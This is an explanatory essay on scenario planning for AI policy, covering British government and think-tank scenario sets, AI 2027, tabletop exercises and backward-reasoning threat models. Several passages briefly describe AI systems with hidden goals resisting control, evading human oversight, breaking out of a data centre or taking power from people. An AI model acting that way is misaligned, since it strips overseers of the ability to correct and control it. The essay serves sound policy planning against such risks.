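# Scenario planning for the next decade of AI: how to describe a bad future and defend against it

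## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict well. The planner describes one or more plausible futures in enough detail to test a plan against them, then changes the plan where it fails. The method developed in American nuclear strategy in the 1950s and spread to the oil business around 1970. In the 2020s, governments and research groups began using it for artificial intelligence (AI), where experts disagree about much of what planners want to know.

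A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, written to test plans. Its author need not believe it is likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or date that somebody can later score. The two are easy to confuse because a scenario full of dates and details reads much like a forecast.

### One question, treated both ways

A forecaster asked whether AI will displace a fifth of office workers by 2032 must first make the question answerable. That means defining who counts as an office worker, which country the question covers, and whether a firm displaces anyone if it stops hiring graduates but lays nobody off. The forecaster also needs a rule for telling the effect of AI from the effect of a recession. The next step is to give a probability, say 10%, and wait to see whether the displacement happens.

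At the end of 2032 the answer is yes or no, and the forecast can be scored. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the displacement did not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it did. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. One question shows very little about a forecaster's skill, but an average over a hundred questions starts to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

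Forecast questions that sound similar can get very different answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the American policy research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Its median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 69 years later, in 2116.

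A scenario planner in a finance ministry would instead suppose that the fifth have lost their jobs and work out how it happened: which jobs went first, how fast, who now has the money, and what the ministry could have seen along the way. Two futures in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) suggest how much the answers can differ. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows after 2028. Employers mainly replace the most junior staff, often just by hiring fewer of them, and people who lose their jobs often accept much lower pay in a new career. In "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of a remote worker's job from 2029, a large share of cognitive workers lose their jobs by 2030, and most of the profits go overseas.

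That last detail matters more to the ministry than the percentage. It would be paying benefits to people who used to pay income tax, while the profits that replaced their wages fell within another country's tax base. The ministry would want to know if it could respond, whether the chance of this is 10% or 30%. As Sarma and colleagues note, decision-makers learn little from a bare probability about whether anything they do would change it.

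Because of this freedom, nobody can grade the scenario in 2033 as they can the forecast. If the displacement never came, the scenario may still have been a good one, and someone who wrote a bad scenario can always say it was not a prediction. So scenarios need some other standard, and the people who developed the method worked hard to find one.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND began using scenarios as a planning tool in the 1950s. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) reports that Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Kahn insisted that the paths were hypothetical, and he saw no use for probabilities. By the 1960s scenarios were a standard part of defence analysis. *Political-Military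 Scenarios* (DeWeerd, 1967), a RAND paper, says that they supply a context for defence decisions and contingency plans and a background for war games.

*The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn founded in the 1960s, defines scenarios as attempts to describe a hypothetical sequence of events "that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". It argues for them largely because they make analysts work through details. Analysts who stay with abstractions can avoid asking who gives which order to whom, and they tend to study no details at all because no one set seems more worth studying than any other. Working through even a few arbitrary cases reveals problems that the abstractions hide.

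The same Hudson text responds to critics of the day. Some complained that only a paranoid mind could invent such crises. The text replies that planners have to care most about the ways things go wrong, and that the real world supplies plenty of examples. It also answers the complaint that scenarios may be divorced from reality by saying that nobody yet knows the reality in question, but that reply would excuse any scenario at all. The text is more convincing when it accepts that a particular scenario can deserve the criticism, and asks that the people in it behave as real decision-makers plausibly would.

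Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, came to Kahn to ask whether the method would work for business. In Millett's telling, they changed the meaning of "scenario" from a sequence of events, like the synopsis of a film, to a state of the world at some future date, with less emphasis on the steps that led there. That contrast is a little too neat, because Wack's team drew its 1973 scenarios as a river running from calm water through rapids to a new habitat, which is surely a sequence. Writers on AI still use both senses.

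In *Scenarios*, the first of two articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, Wack (1985) describes how Shell developed its approach to scenarios, mostly through failed attempts. An early trial in France combined two obvious unknowns, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market, into four futures. These were of little help in making decisions. The planners then built a broader set for top management, which was consistent and covered a wide range, but it met the same "so what?" response. Wack concluded that he had given managers raw uncertainty and nothing on which to exercise their judgement.

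His team therefore studied the actors one by one. Iran's reserves would soon start to fall, so Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground. Neither country had to be hostile to the West to act this way, and Wack remarks that Shell's planners would have done the same in Iran's place. An oil shock now looked to him like a "predetermined" event. He compares it to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, where anyone who sees the rain knows that the flood will reach the cities downstream within days. The date of the shock and the size of the price rise remained uncertain.

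In September 1972 Shell's planners showed the company's top managers two families of futures, one with a disruption and one in which there was enough oil. They built the second family to show what it would take to avoid a disruption. One of its scenarios, called "three-miracles", needed huge finds in every oil province at once, producer countries willing to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident in a market without spare capacity. Managers who had been assuming business as usual could now see the conditions it depended on.

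Even so, Wack reckoned that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the warning before the embargo of October 1973. He concluded that a good document was not enough, and that the scenarios had to change managers' picture of the world, because people choose among the options that picture contains. This is Wack's own account from twelve years later. It is the clearest statement of what he thought the scenarios were for, but it does not establish how much they helped Shell.

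It also gives us a way to judge a set of scenarios. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of both articles in the *Journal of Management Development*, reports two tests from Wack: whether managers could later look back and find that the set had missed something important, and whether it leads anyone to act differently. He also wanted scenarios to describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world". By that measure, three scenarios in which 10%, 20% and 30% of office workers lose their jobs would be a poor set. "Slow Burn" and "Transformation Economy" make a better pair because the reasons behind the numbers differ too.

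Wack left probabilities out of his scenarios for much the same reason. Millett writes that Wack saw statistical forecasts as the opiate of corporate strategy and feared that people would treat a scenario with a probability attached as just another forecast. Millett, who has done more than a hundred scenario projects, disagrees. He finds that teams told to treat all scenarios equally drift towards the ones that interest them, which tend to flatter the company, and that having to assign probabilities exposes this.

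### Four kinds of scenario

Scenario methods have multiplied since. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, repeat another writer's description of "methodological chaos" and do not expect it to end soon. For AI, it is enough to sort scenarios by the question each one is meant to answer.

An exploratory set of scenarios describes several contrasting futures that could happen, without favouring any of them. For example, the Government Office for Science built five scenarios for 2030 from six uncertain factors, and did not estimate how likely each one is. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see how it fares.

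Some scenarios answer the question "What do we expect?" with a descriptive narrative, a single story that its writers think is close to the likely course of events. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025 as its best guess at the next few years. This type of scenario is the closest to a forecast, and readers can fairly judge it by whether events happen on the dates it gives.

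In one kind of scenario, the author imagines a disaster and works backward to explain how it happened. One example is the computer scientist Boaz Barak's July 2026 essay on how the next decade of AI could go badly. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, uses the term "threat model" for a description of an existential catastrophe and the path that leads to it. A useful objection to such a scenario is that some step in it could not happen, or that an existing safeguard would stop it. Objecting that it is improbable mostly misses its purpose.

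A prescriptive scenario shows what we should do by describing a future in which people act well and the outcome is good. *AI 2040*, also from the AI Futures Project, is a recent example. Convergence Analysis calls the general idea a "theory of victory" and notes that researchers have published far fewer of these than threat models. It considers this unfortunate because aiming for one outcome is easier than steering away from many.

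### Why planners of AI policy use scenarios

Attempts to forecast AI have had rather poor, or at least inconclusive, results. Convergence Analysis collects the evidence. The researchers who run the big survey of AI experts warn against relying on the answers, since respondents disagree widely and answer differently when a question is rephrased. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus narrowly beat chance, although another analysis, using different questions, found that the platform did better. The Forecasting Research Institute had subject experts and people with strong forecasting records discuss existential risks for months. Each side had an incentive to persuade the other, but neither changed its views on AI much.

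Expert opinion also shifts quickly, so a government that waited for experts to agree on a date would wait a long time. The median of 2047 in the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the year before.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND argue that governments should prepare for the early arrival of very capable AI without waiting for agreement on how likely it is, as defence ministries do with other threats. Military planners disagree about the odds of a war over Taiwan or of another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, but they prepare for both. They pick contingencies that are plausible, would matter greatly and demand preparation, and they develop responses.

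The comparison is a good one, but planners still have to judge probabilities. No ministry can prepare for everything, and a planner who dismisses a contingency as implausible has judged its odds, even if she doesn't write down a number. Sarma and colleagues do not suggest discarding forecasts, since they think trends in computing power and investment carry real information. Convergence Analysis sees the two methods as complementary. If a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, the planner needs to know which scenarios are more likely, which gives her a specific question for forecasters.

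Planning for AI also differs from military planning because generals can study past invasions, whereas nobody has any experience of machines that outperform people at most work. But Kahn's generation had never seen a nuclear war between two nuclear powers either, and the Hudson Institute text offers scenarios as artificial case histories for use when real cases are scarce.

### The AI terms, and what AI could do by 2026

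All AI scenarios share a few terms. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from data and stores it as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a handful of companies make them. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone with the hardware can run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. Chinese companies have led in open-weight models since DeepSeek's release in January 2025, according to the Government Office for Science.

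An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, whereas a chatbot only answers. Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. In "Take-Off", the most extreme of the British scenarios, training has accidentally given leading systems hidden goals, including resisting control and gaining influence.

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of building better ones. This matters a lot to scenario writers because each improvement could speed up the next. Sarma and colleagues call it the most relevant early indicator of a sudden jump in capability, and note that OpenAI described a February 2026 model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself".

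In June 2026 the Government Office for Science reported that AI systems pass professional exams in law and medicine, write working software from plain instructions, and outperform experts with doctorates on some open-ended science questions, but still fail in other areas in ways that are hard to foresee. The research organisation METR measures the length of software task a model can finish on its own about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. That length rose from around four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026. A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable, and the Office cautions that software tasks are tidier than most work. But the twelve-hour figure was four months old when the Office published it, and developers have released stronger models since, so in October 2026 it is best treated as a minimum.

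## Choosing the variables that separate one future from another

Wack wanted scenarios to describe different worlds. But AI futures can differ in hundreds of ways, and a planner has time to write perhaps five of them, so the planner must choose which differences matter. Recent AI projects mostly follow the same steps. They list the factors that could shape the future of AI, keep those that are both important and uncertain, and give each two or more possible values. Then they combine the values, remove the combinations that could not happen, and pick a few contrasting futures from the rest.

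Planners call a factor a critical uncertainty only if it matters greatly to the outcome and nobody knows what its value will be. When British officials wrote the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), mostly during 2023, they were fairly sure of several important developments, such as frontier models continuing to improve and a few companies staying at or near the front. They put these in the background of every scenario, because something that happens in every future can't distinguish one future from another.

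Morphological analysis means listing every combination of the variables' values and removing those that cannot occur together. The list grows quickly, and Convergence Analysis puts the limit of plain reasoning at about four to six variables. It describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield that had 486 combinations, too many to work through, so they mostly examined each variable separately. Doing so can miss cases where the best value of one variable depends on another. For example, most people who worry about AI would rather have twenty years to prepare for human-level systems than five, but if such systems turned out to be easy to make safe, the same people might want the benefits sooner.

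Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables, which gave 15,116,544 possible combinations. They surveyed experts and had a computer group the answers into four clusters, which became their scenarios. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts, which may not be very reliable for AI.

### The British set: from 32 futures to five

For its 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. It then described two plausible but extreme outcomes for each in 2030. At the low end of capability, AI systems respond when asked, under human oversight, and do not improve themselves. At the high end, an early general intelligence sets its own goals and acts in the physical world. The Office admitted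 that this two-way split was unrealistic, but it needed a manageable number of futures and planned to restore the detail later.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The Office compared each outcome with every other and removed the combinations that looked especially implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose a diverse and interesting final set of five.

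So eight futures dropped out after the Office had accepted them as coherent, though nobody had shown that they could not happen. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) warn in *Polyscene* that people in scenario workshops tend to favour the futures that feel most familiar, and say the evidence that scenario planning corrects such biases is mixed. They are promoting an alternative that generates scenarios automatically, but their concern applies to any vote on which futures are interesting.

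The Government Office for Science kept most of this framework in its June 2026 update. After peer review, it separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is distinct from how AI affects their jobs. This made six critical uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. In the table, a closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private.

| Critical uncertainty | A score of 1 in 2030 | A score of 5 in 2030 |
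|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work and learns from its mistakes |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, and closed models far outperform open ones | Many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and open models are about as capable as closed ones |
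| Security | Systems often evade human control, and severe malfunctions and misuse are widespread | Systems act as intended and stay under control, and malfunctions and misuse are rarer and milder |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and with tight limits on its autonomy | AI runs through business and daily life, with wide access and autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI mostly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles |
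| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict and disrupts supply chains | Competition persists, but countries share governance standards and supply chains are fairly stable |

Scores of 1 and 5 mark the limits of what the Office finds plausible for 2030. Even at 1 on capability, AI in 2030 is substantially better than it was in June 2026, and even at 5 on security, some people still misuse it. A higher score isn't always better. Most people would hope for a 5 on security but a 1 on labour displacement, so adding up a scenario's scores wouldn't measure how good or bad it is.

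The ends of a variable's range can go out of date quickly. In 2023, the low end was AI that only responds when asked, but agents had already passed it by 2026.

Six uncertainties on a five-point scale have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, or 64 if each is limited to its two extremes. The Office says it combined the uncertainties using research and expert judgement, then tested the results in workshops and peer review. It does not report going through either set of combinations or holding another vote. Four of the five scenarios are based on the 2023 set. The Office merged two old scenarios about very advanced AI, which made room for "Augmented Growth", a more favourable future added for balance. Some of the scenarios it kept changed a lot. "Open Frontier", for example, scores 1 on capability, while its predecessor scored 3. The 2023 vote therefore still has a large influence on which futures British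 officials consider, although the experts voted on rather different versions of them.

Both sets of scenarios leave out new British policy so that officials can test their own policies, and this made the 2023 set gloomier. Most of the experts the Office consulted thought a good outcome would need government action, so the Office deliberately wrote no largely benign scenario. It conceded that it is implausible that a government would do nothing until 2030.

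The rule is also hard to follow. In the scenario "Augmented Growth", the Five Eyes countries, including Britain, have agreed on international safety standards with other allies. An official could not easily use this scenario to test whether Britain should push for such standards, because Britain has apparently already done so.

### Nine yes-or-no variables at the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its set between August 2024 and April 2025 and explained its method in more detail. It began with 25 candidate variables and kept nine. Each had to be relevant to decisions, meaning it could change big ones such as where billions in investment go or which safety research comes first. Each also had to be causally independent, which ruled out variables that mainly act through another variable or mainly follow from one. The Centre dropped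 a global recession as too far upstream, for instance, because it would affect AI mostly by making it harder to pay for training large models.

The nine survivors are economically useful agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, a scalable method of alignment, a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner among developers, powerful open-weight models, escalating US-China rivalry, and a multilateral safety agreement. Each is either true or false, and most have a threshold:

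- Automated AI research is true if AI agents can speed up the entire research and development process "by at least a factor 3x", whether or not anyone uses them to do it.
- Powerful open-weight models exist if the public can obtain the weights of at least one model whose training took more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs.
- A multilateral agreement exists if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have set up a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above a certain level.

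Thresholds like these can settle arguments. Two analysts could disagree about whether US-China rivalry has escalated, but they can check whether both governments have put more than $10 billion into projects to beat each other, which is one of the ways the Centre defines escalation. Thresholds can also produce odd results. The Centre counts guardrails as insufficient if they allow misuse that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or shifts an election by more than 3%, so an attack that killed 50,000 people would not by itself show that the guardrails had failed.

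The Centre and the British Office made opposite choices about job loss. The Centre dropped it as a variable because it thought job loss depended largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which the variable for automated research partly captures. The Office made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, so it can distinguish "Augmented Growth" from "Transformation Economy", which both score 3 on capability but score 2 and 4 respectively on displacement. The Centre's nine variables cannot capture that difference. A finance ministry would need it, but a team worried about who controls the most powerful systems might not.

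Nine yes-or-no variables have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre looked for pairs and triplets of values that did not belong together. This is efficient because ruling out one pair removes every combination that contains it, which is 2⁷ = 128 of the 512. The Centre published four such exclusions, and applying them exactly as printed leaves 210 combinations.

The team then used its judgement to sort the remaining futures into about ten archetypes, merging futures if the differences between them would not affect a policymaker's decision. Feedback from a group of 20 experts changed the stories again. For example, the draft arms-race scenario led to acute conflict, but reviewers suggested that the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff. The Centre kept both versions, and it eventually published five scenarios with two endings each.

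### Three rules that do not match their definitions

One of the Centre for Future Generations' rules removes futures that have a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead but no multilateral agreement. In the Centre's table of variables, a narrow lead means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and a clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of all its competitors. If the front-runner is American, both cannot be true, so the rule makes sense. But the explanation printed with the rule describes the narrow lead as *at least* a year. Under that definition the two conditions are compatible, and the rule would remove every future in which one American company is far ahead and there is no agreement. The table's definition also fails when the front-runner is Chinese, because an American developer that trails it is, taken literally, less than a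 year ahead, so the rule removes that future too.

The rule on open-weight models seems to be the wrong way round. The Centre explains that it wanted to keep only the futures in which people misuse these models on a large scale. But the printed rule removes futures that combine powerful open-weight models with insufficient guardrails, which is where one would expect the misuse. The mistake doesn't show in the total, because the correct pairing also removes 128 combinations. Reversing the rule would only partly help, since the Centre defines guardrails for closed models and biological design tools, and good guardrails on a closed model do not stop anyone from misusing an open one.

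More strangely, the Centre's rule on alignment excludes futures with neither automated AI research nor a scalable method of alignment. The Centre reasonably considers alignment less critical when research is not automated, but this rule would have ruled out the real world as it was when the scenarios were published. The Centre presumably meant to ignore alignment in the slower futures, but the rule as printed keeps only those in which somebody has solved it.

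These errors probably did little harm to the published scenarios, because the team wrote those by hand and knew what it meant. One of those scenarios is about widespread misuse of open-weight models. The errors would matter more to someone who reused the rules to build a new set. People who prune by hand rely on memory for what each variable means, and that meaning can change between writing the table and writing the rule. Writing every rule as a logical condition and having a program apply it would help. Checking that the rules don't exclude the present day takes a minute and would have caught the problem with alignment.

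The Centre deserves some credit for publishing its rules, because outsiders could not find these mistakes otherwise. The British Office gives the totals of 32, 13 and 5 in its account of the 2023 method but doesn't say which combinations it removed.

### A worked example with three variables

Automated AI research, escalating US-China rivalry and a multilateral agreement are three of the Centre's variables. Each can be present or absent, so they have 2³ = 8 combinations. The Centre's remaining rule is that rivalry does not escalate without automated research. A planner could add her own rule, that escalating rivalry and an agreement cannot exist together, to see how much one rule changes the set of possible futures.

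| Automated research | Escalating rivalry | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Stays |
| No | No | Yes | Stays |
| No | Yes | No | Out: rivalry without automated research |
| No | Yes | Yes | Out under either rule |
| Yes | No | No | Stays |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stays |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stays |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Out: rivalry with an agreement |

The Centre's rule removes two of the eight combinations, and the planner's rule removes one more, leaving five. Every remaining future with an arms race also has automated research, so a government that used this set would never ask what to do about an arms race over more ordinary AI.

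I would hesitate to delete that future. Governments act on what they expect, so they may make AI a national-security priority before it can speed up its own development, though the Centre for Future Generations argues that this is unlikely. A defence ministry that thinks automated research might be three years away has good reason to start its $10 billion project now, because it may be too late once a rival has the technology. States can also compete over drones, cyberattacks and chips, none of which requires automated research.

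"Open Frontier", from the Government Office for Science, comes close to the combination the Centre rules out. In this scenario, AI speeds up research without fully automating it, yet the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres of influence, and conflict in East Asia limits the supply of computing power. It is an imperfect counterexample because AI might still make research three times faster, which would meet the Centre's definition, and because the Office does not mention rival government projects of the size the Centre has in mind.

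The Centre's rule has some support in its scenario "Plateau", where AI progress stalls, defence analysts decide that AI will not give either side a decisive edge, and talk of an arms race fades. That could well happen in some slow futures, but it does not justify deleting the slow futures where such talk continues. The planner's rule is no safer, because even the highest score for global cooperation in the Office's table allows strategic competition and military use of AI to continue alongside shared standards.

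A planner can safely delete a combination if its definitions contradict each other. Rules about how governments behave are closer to guesses. If she needs a shorter list, she can set aside the futures those rules exclude and record why, so that somebody can restore them if a guess looks wrong.

### The two-by-two grid

Many planners avoid most of this work by choosing only the two variables they consider most uncertain. They give each variable two extremes and cross them to get four futures, which everyone in the workshop can see at once. But Wack tried a grid of this kind early on in France, and it was unhelpful.

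A scenario grid can put very different futures in the same box. If a planner sorts futures by whether research is automated and whether there is a multilateral agreement, the box for "automated research, no agreement" contains both an arms race between two governments and a world in which one company quietly pulls ahead. A defence against one could be useless against the other.

Even so, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* returns to a grid to present its five scenarios. The two variables are whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete. The grid has only four boxes, so at least two scenarios must share one, and some other variable must distinguish them. The grid helps readers see how the scenarios relate, but it would have been a poor way to find them.

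Planners can also narrow a larger set of scenarios to suit one decision. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care mainly wanted to know how the health and care system would use and govern advanced AI, so it treated high AI capability as given and worked only with the three 2026 scenarios that assume it. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves the department's plans untested against a slowdown in AI progress.

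### What any grid leaves out

A grid can only combine the variables already on its list, however many there are. Britain's Government Office for Science tries to compensate by adding surprises afterwards. In 2023 it attached "wildcards", more radical outcomes, to each uncertainty. In 2026 it asked officials to consider what happens if a policy fails, if a trend stops, or if something occurs that nobody expected. In one of its examples, safety checks on AI fail because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its possible uses.

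Planners can also look for surprises among the variables they rejected. The Centre dropped a Chinese move against Taiwan from its core variables because its effects would come mainly through chip supplies and US-China rivalry. One of the ten endings still includes an invasion of Taiwan, which is reasonable because an event can be a poor way to sort futures and still be the one a government most needs to prepare for.

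Variables that move together cause a different problem. According to the Office's glossary, axes should be independent of each other, but its evidence tables link nearly all of them. More capable AI tends to mean lower security, because safety measures lag behind, and it could also drive countries into an arms race or alarm them enough to cooperate. If the variables were independent, every combination would be possible and planners could not rule any out. But planners who assume too much dependence will discard possible futures without noticing.

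This seems to have happened with adoption. Every scenario in the 2026 set that scores 3 or more on capability also scores 4 or 5 on adoption. The Office acknowledges that adoption could be low even with very capable AI if access is limited, or if laws and habits get in the way. None of the five scenarios covers that case, so a ministry that wants to test a plan against it has to write its own scenario.

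A grid also does not show the order of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that morphological analysis produces an end state, and that many different sequences of events can lead to the same one. "Augmented Growth" scores 5 on security in 2030 because dangerous incidents in earlier years pushed developers and governments to act. A department that planned only for the 2030 score would be unprepared for those earlier incidents.

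The order of events can also make an impossible combination possible, or the reverse. Rivalry and an agreement may be incompatible in any single year, but over a decade an arms race could frighten both sides into a treaty. Abdelwahed and colleagues give an example of the reverse from a simplified version of Shell's oil crisis. A united cartel can impose an embargo and can later split, but an embargo that continues after the split makes no sense, because the divided members could no longer enforce it.

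## Writing the chain of events that leads to the bad outcome

Once a planner has picked an end state, she has to work out how the world gets there, because any defence has to take effect before then. The events form a chain in which each must happen for the next to follow. She can start from today and ask what happens next, or start from the disaster and ask what caused it.

### Working forward from the present

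The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a well-documented example of working forward. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the group, told Jasmine Sun in the interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025) that the published story grew out of a December 2024 draft, on which more than 100 people commented. The authors spent the next couple of months working through the comments while the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. Kokotajlo estimates that the whole project took five people working full-time for more than half a year.

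He thinks going period by period makes writers notice things they would otherwise miss. Working year by year on his 2021 scenario, he had to consider what chatbots would answer when millions of people asked about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull answers and that customers would then complain. While writing an unpublished scenario, he realised that once one company is clearly ahead, its competitors have a new reason to call for safety regulation.

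The evidence for each link gets weaker as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the story's 2027, AI speeds up AI research, so an error about one month carries over into the next. The AI Futures Project thinks that year's progress could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than the scenario describes. The disaster comes after this point, so the part that matters most to a planner has the least evidence behind it.

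After finishing the first ending, a disaster, the AI Futures Project added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. It found this branch harder to write because the story had to get from a difficult situation to a good outcome. A writer who has already chosen the ending is tempted to make people wiser or luckier than they have been so far, so readers should check for this in the causal links just after a branch point.

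### What tabletop exercises add

When the scenario reached 2027, its authors stopped writing and ran tabletop exercises, in which people act out the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. About 25 of these exercises informed the scenario, according to its introduction, but the group's *About Us* page gives the number as "more than a dozen".

An exercise lasts four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. It starts at the point in the story, April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any person. China has stolen the model's weights and can run its own copy. The AI Futures Project starts the game here because it considers this the last point in the story that is close to a robust prediction. After that, it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

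The main benefit is that each actor has somebody looking after its interests. An author working alone writes both sides of every negotiation and can easily make one side too willing to agree. A player who has spent an hour as China's leader is less likely to accept a bad treaty just to make the plot work.

Players also come up with moves the authors had not considered. Kokotajlo's favourite example is a game in which someone asked the advanced AI systems to build a reliable lie detector. This made a treaty possible between two governments that did not trust each other, because each could question the other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking it. But the American president also used the lie detector to test the loyalty of his own people, many of whom failed, and this led to a coup and a countercoup. The authors considered turning one of the games directly into their scenario,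 but instead wrote the story from scratch and borrowed ideas from the games.

Most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. All of them include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few reach a world war. The games are good for finding links in the chain of events, but how often an event occurs in them is a poor guide to how likely it is. Every game begins with the weights stolen and the superhuman programmer built, so they provide no evidence about whether either will happen. The players have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists, and none of them has to live with the consequences of a war.

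### Writing a scenario in an afternoon

Few planners can give a scenario half a year and five staff. Before *AI 2027*, its co-author Eli Lifland helped run a workshop that tried a much less demanding version. Participants each wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, then met in groups of three to review and revise them. Organisers had them imagine watching a colleague's scenario come true up to a given stage, and ask how that would change their expected date for superintelligence and their estimates of the chances of a good future and of humanity losing control.

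Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. Lifland thought its main value was getting people to do something they had already been meaning to do. Another group later repeated the exercise without the probability questions, and its organisers thought this was an improvement. They also added forecasts of seven AI test scores, but afterwards wished they had stuck to about three. Happy participants don't prove that the scenarios were any good, but the workshop took only an afternoon or so.

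Kokotajlo describes a similar exercise with three hours of writing and an hour of reading. The organisers taped the scenarios to a wall, ordered from the fastest future to the slowest. Two people could then look for the first point where their scenarios diverged. For example, they might agree about the next three years, but then one expects a sudden acceleration and the other a gradual change in the economy. They can then discuss that specific disagreement, and they have a date by which they will know who was right.

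Good scenarios are hard to get. The AI Futures Project offered prizes for alternative scenarios and received about 15 entries. Kokotajlo thought most of them were poor. Some skipped large parts of the timeline. In one, life was normal until a superintelligence broke out of its data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global governance.

### Working backward from the disaster

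A writer who starts from the present and follows the most likely path may never arrive at a disaster. Boaz Barak thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well, so a scenario he wrote this way would presumably have a good ending and be of little use for planning defences. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), he therefore assumes that within a decade or so the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks what could have led to that. The year in the title is not a prediction, and he says 2035 or 2040 would do as well.

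His answers fall into five families, which can overlap:

- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- AI systems act against people's interests, and cause mass harm or take power from them.
- A few people gain control of a democracy, either through enormous wealth or by using AI to make its government authoritarian.
- The balance of power shifts, and authoritarian countries come to dominate democratic ones.
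- Several lesser harms combine into a disaster with no single cause, which Barak calls a "hot mess". If things do go badly, he guesses that it will be like this.

Barak separates the families of disasters because a defence against one can make another worse. If a government reserves the best models for itself and a few trusted companies, terrorists will find them harder to get. But the government and those companies will then have a large advantage over everyone else, which is how some of the other disasters begin.

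For the "hot mess", Barak sketches a chain of events from job losses to a first strike by the United States or China. For the other families, he mostly discusses causes and remedies or refers to other people's stories. His essay is a good list of endings, but to test a defence against most of them, a planner has to write the chain herself.

### The premortem and the evidence for it

Businesses have a smaller version of Barak's exercise. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a meeting held after a team has heard its plan but before work starts. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has a full list. Afterwards the project manager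 uses the list to strengthen the plan.

Klein designed the premortem for people who have doubts but don't like to voice them. At one company, an executive explained that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired, which would be awkward to say in an ordinary planning meeting. In another session, someone who had kept quiet through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that a piece of military software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

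In support, Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Jason Collins, in the online chapter *The premortem*, points out that this overstates the result. People in the experiment gave about 30% more reasons, and the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

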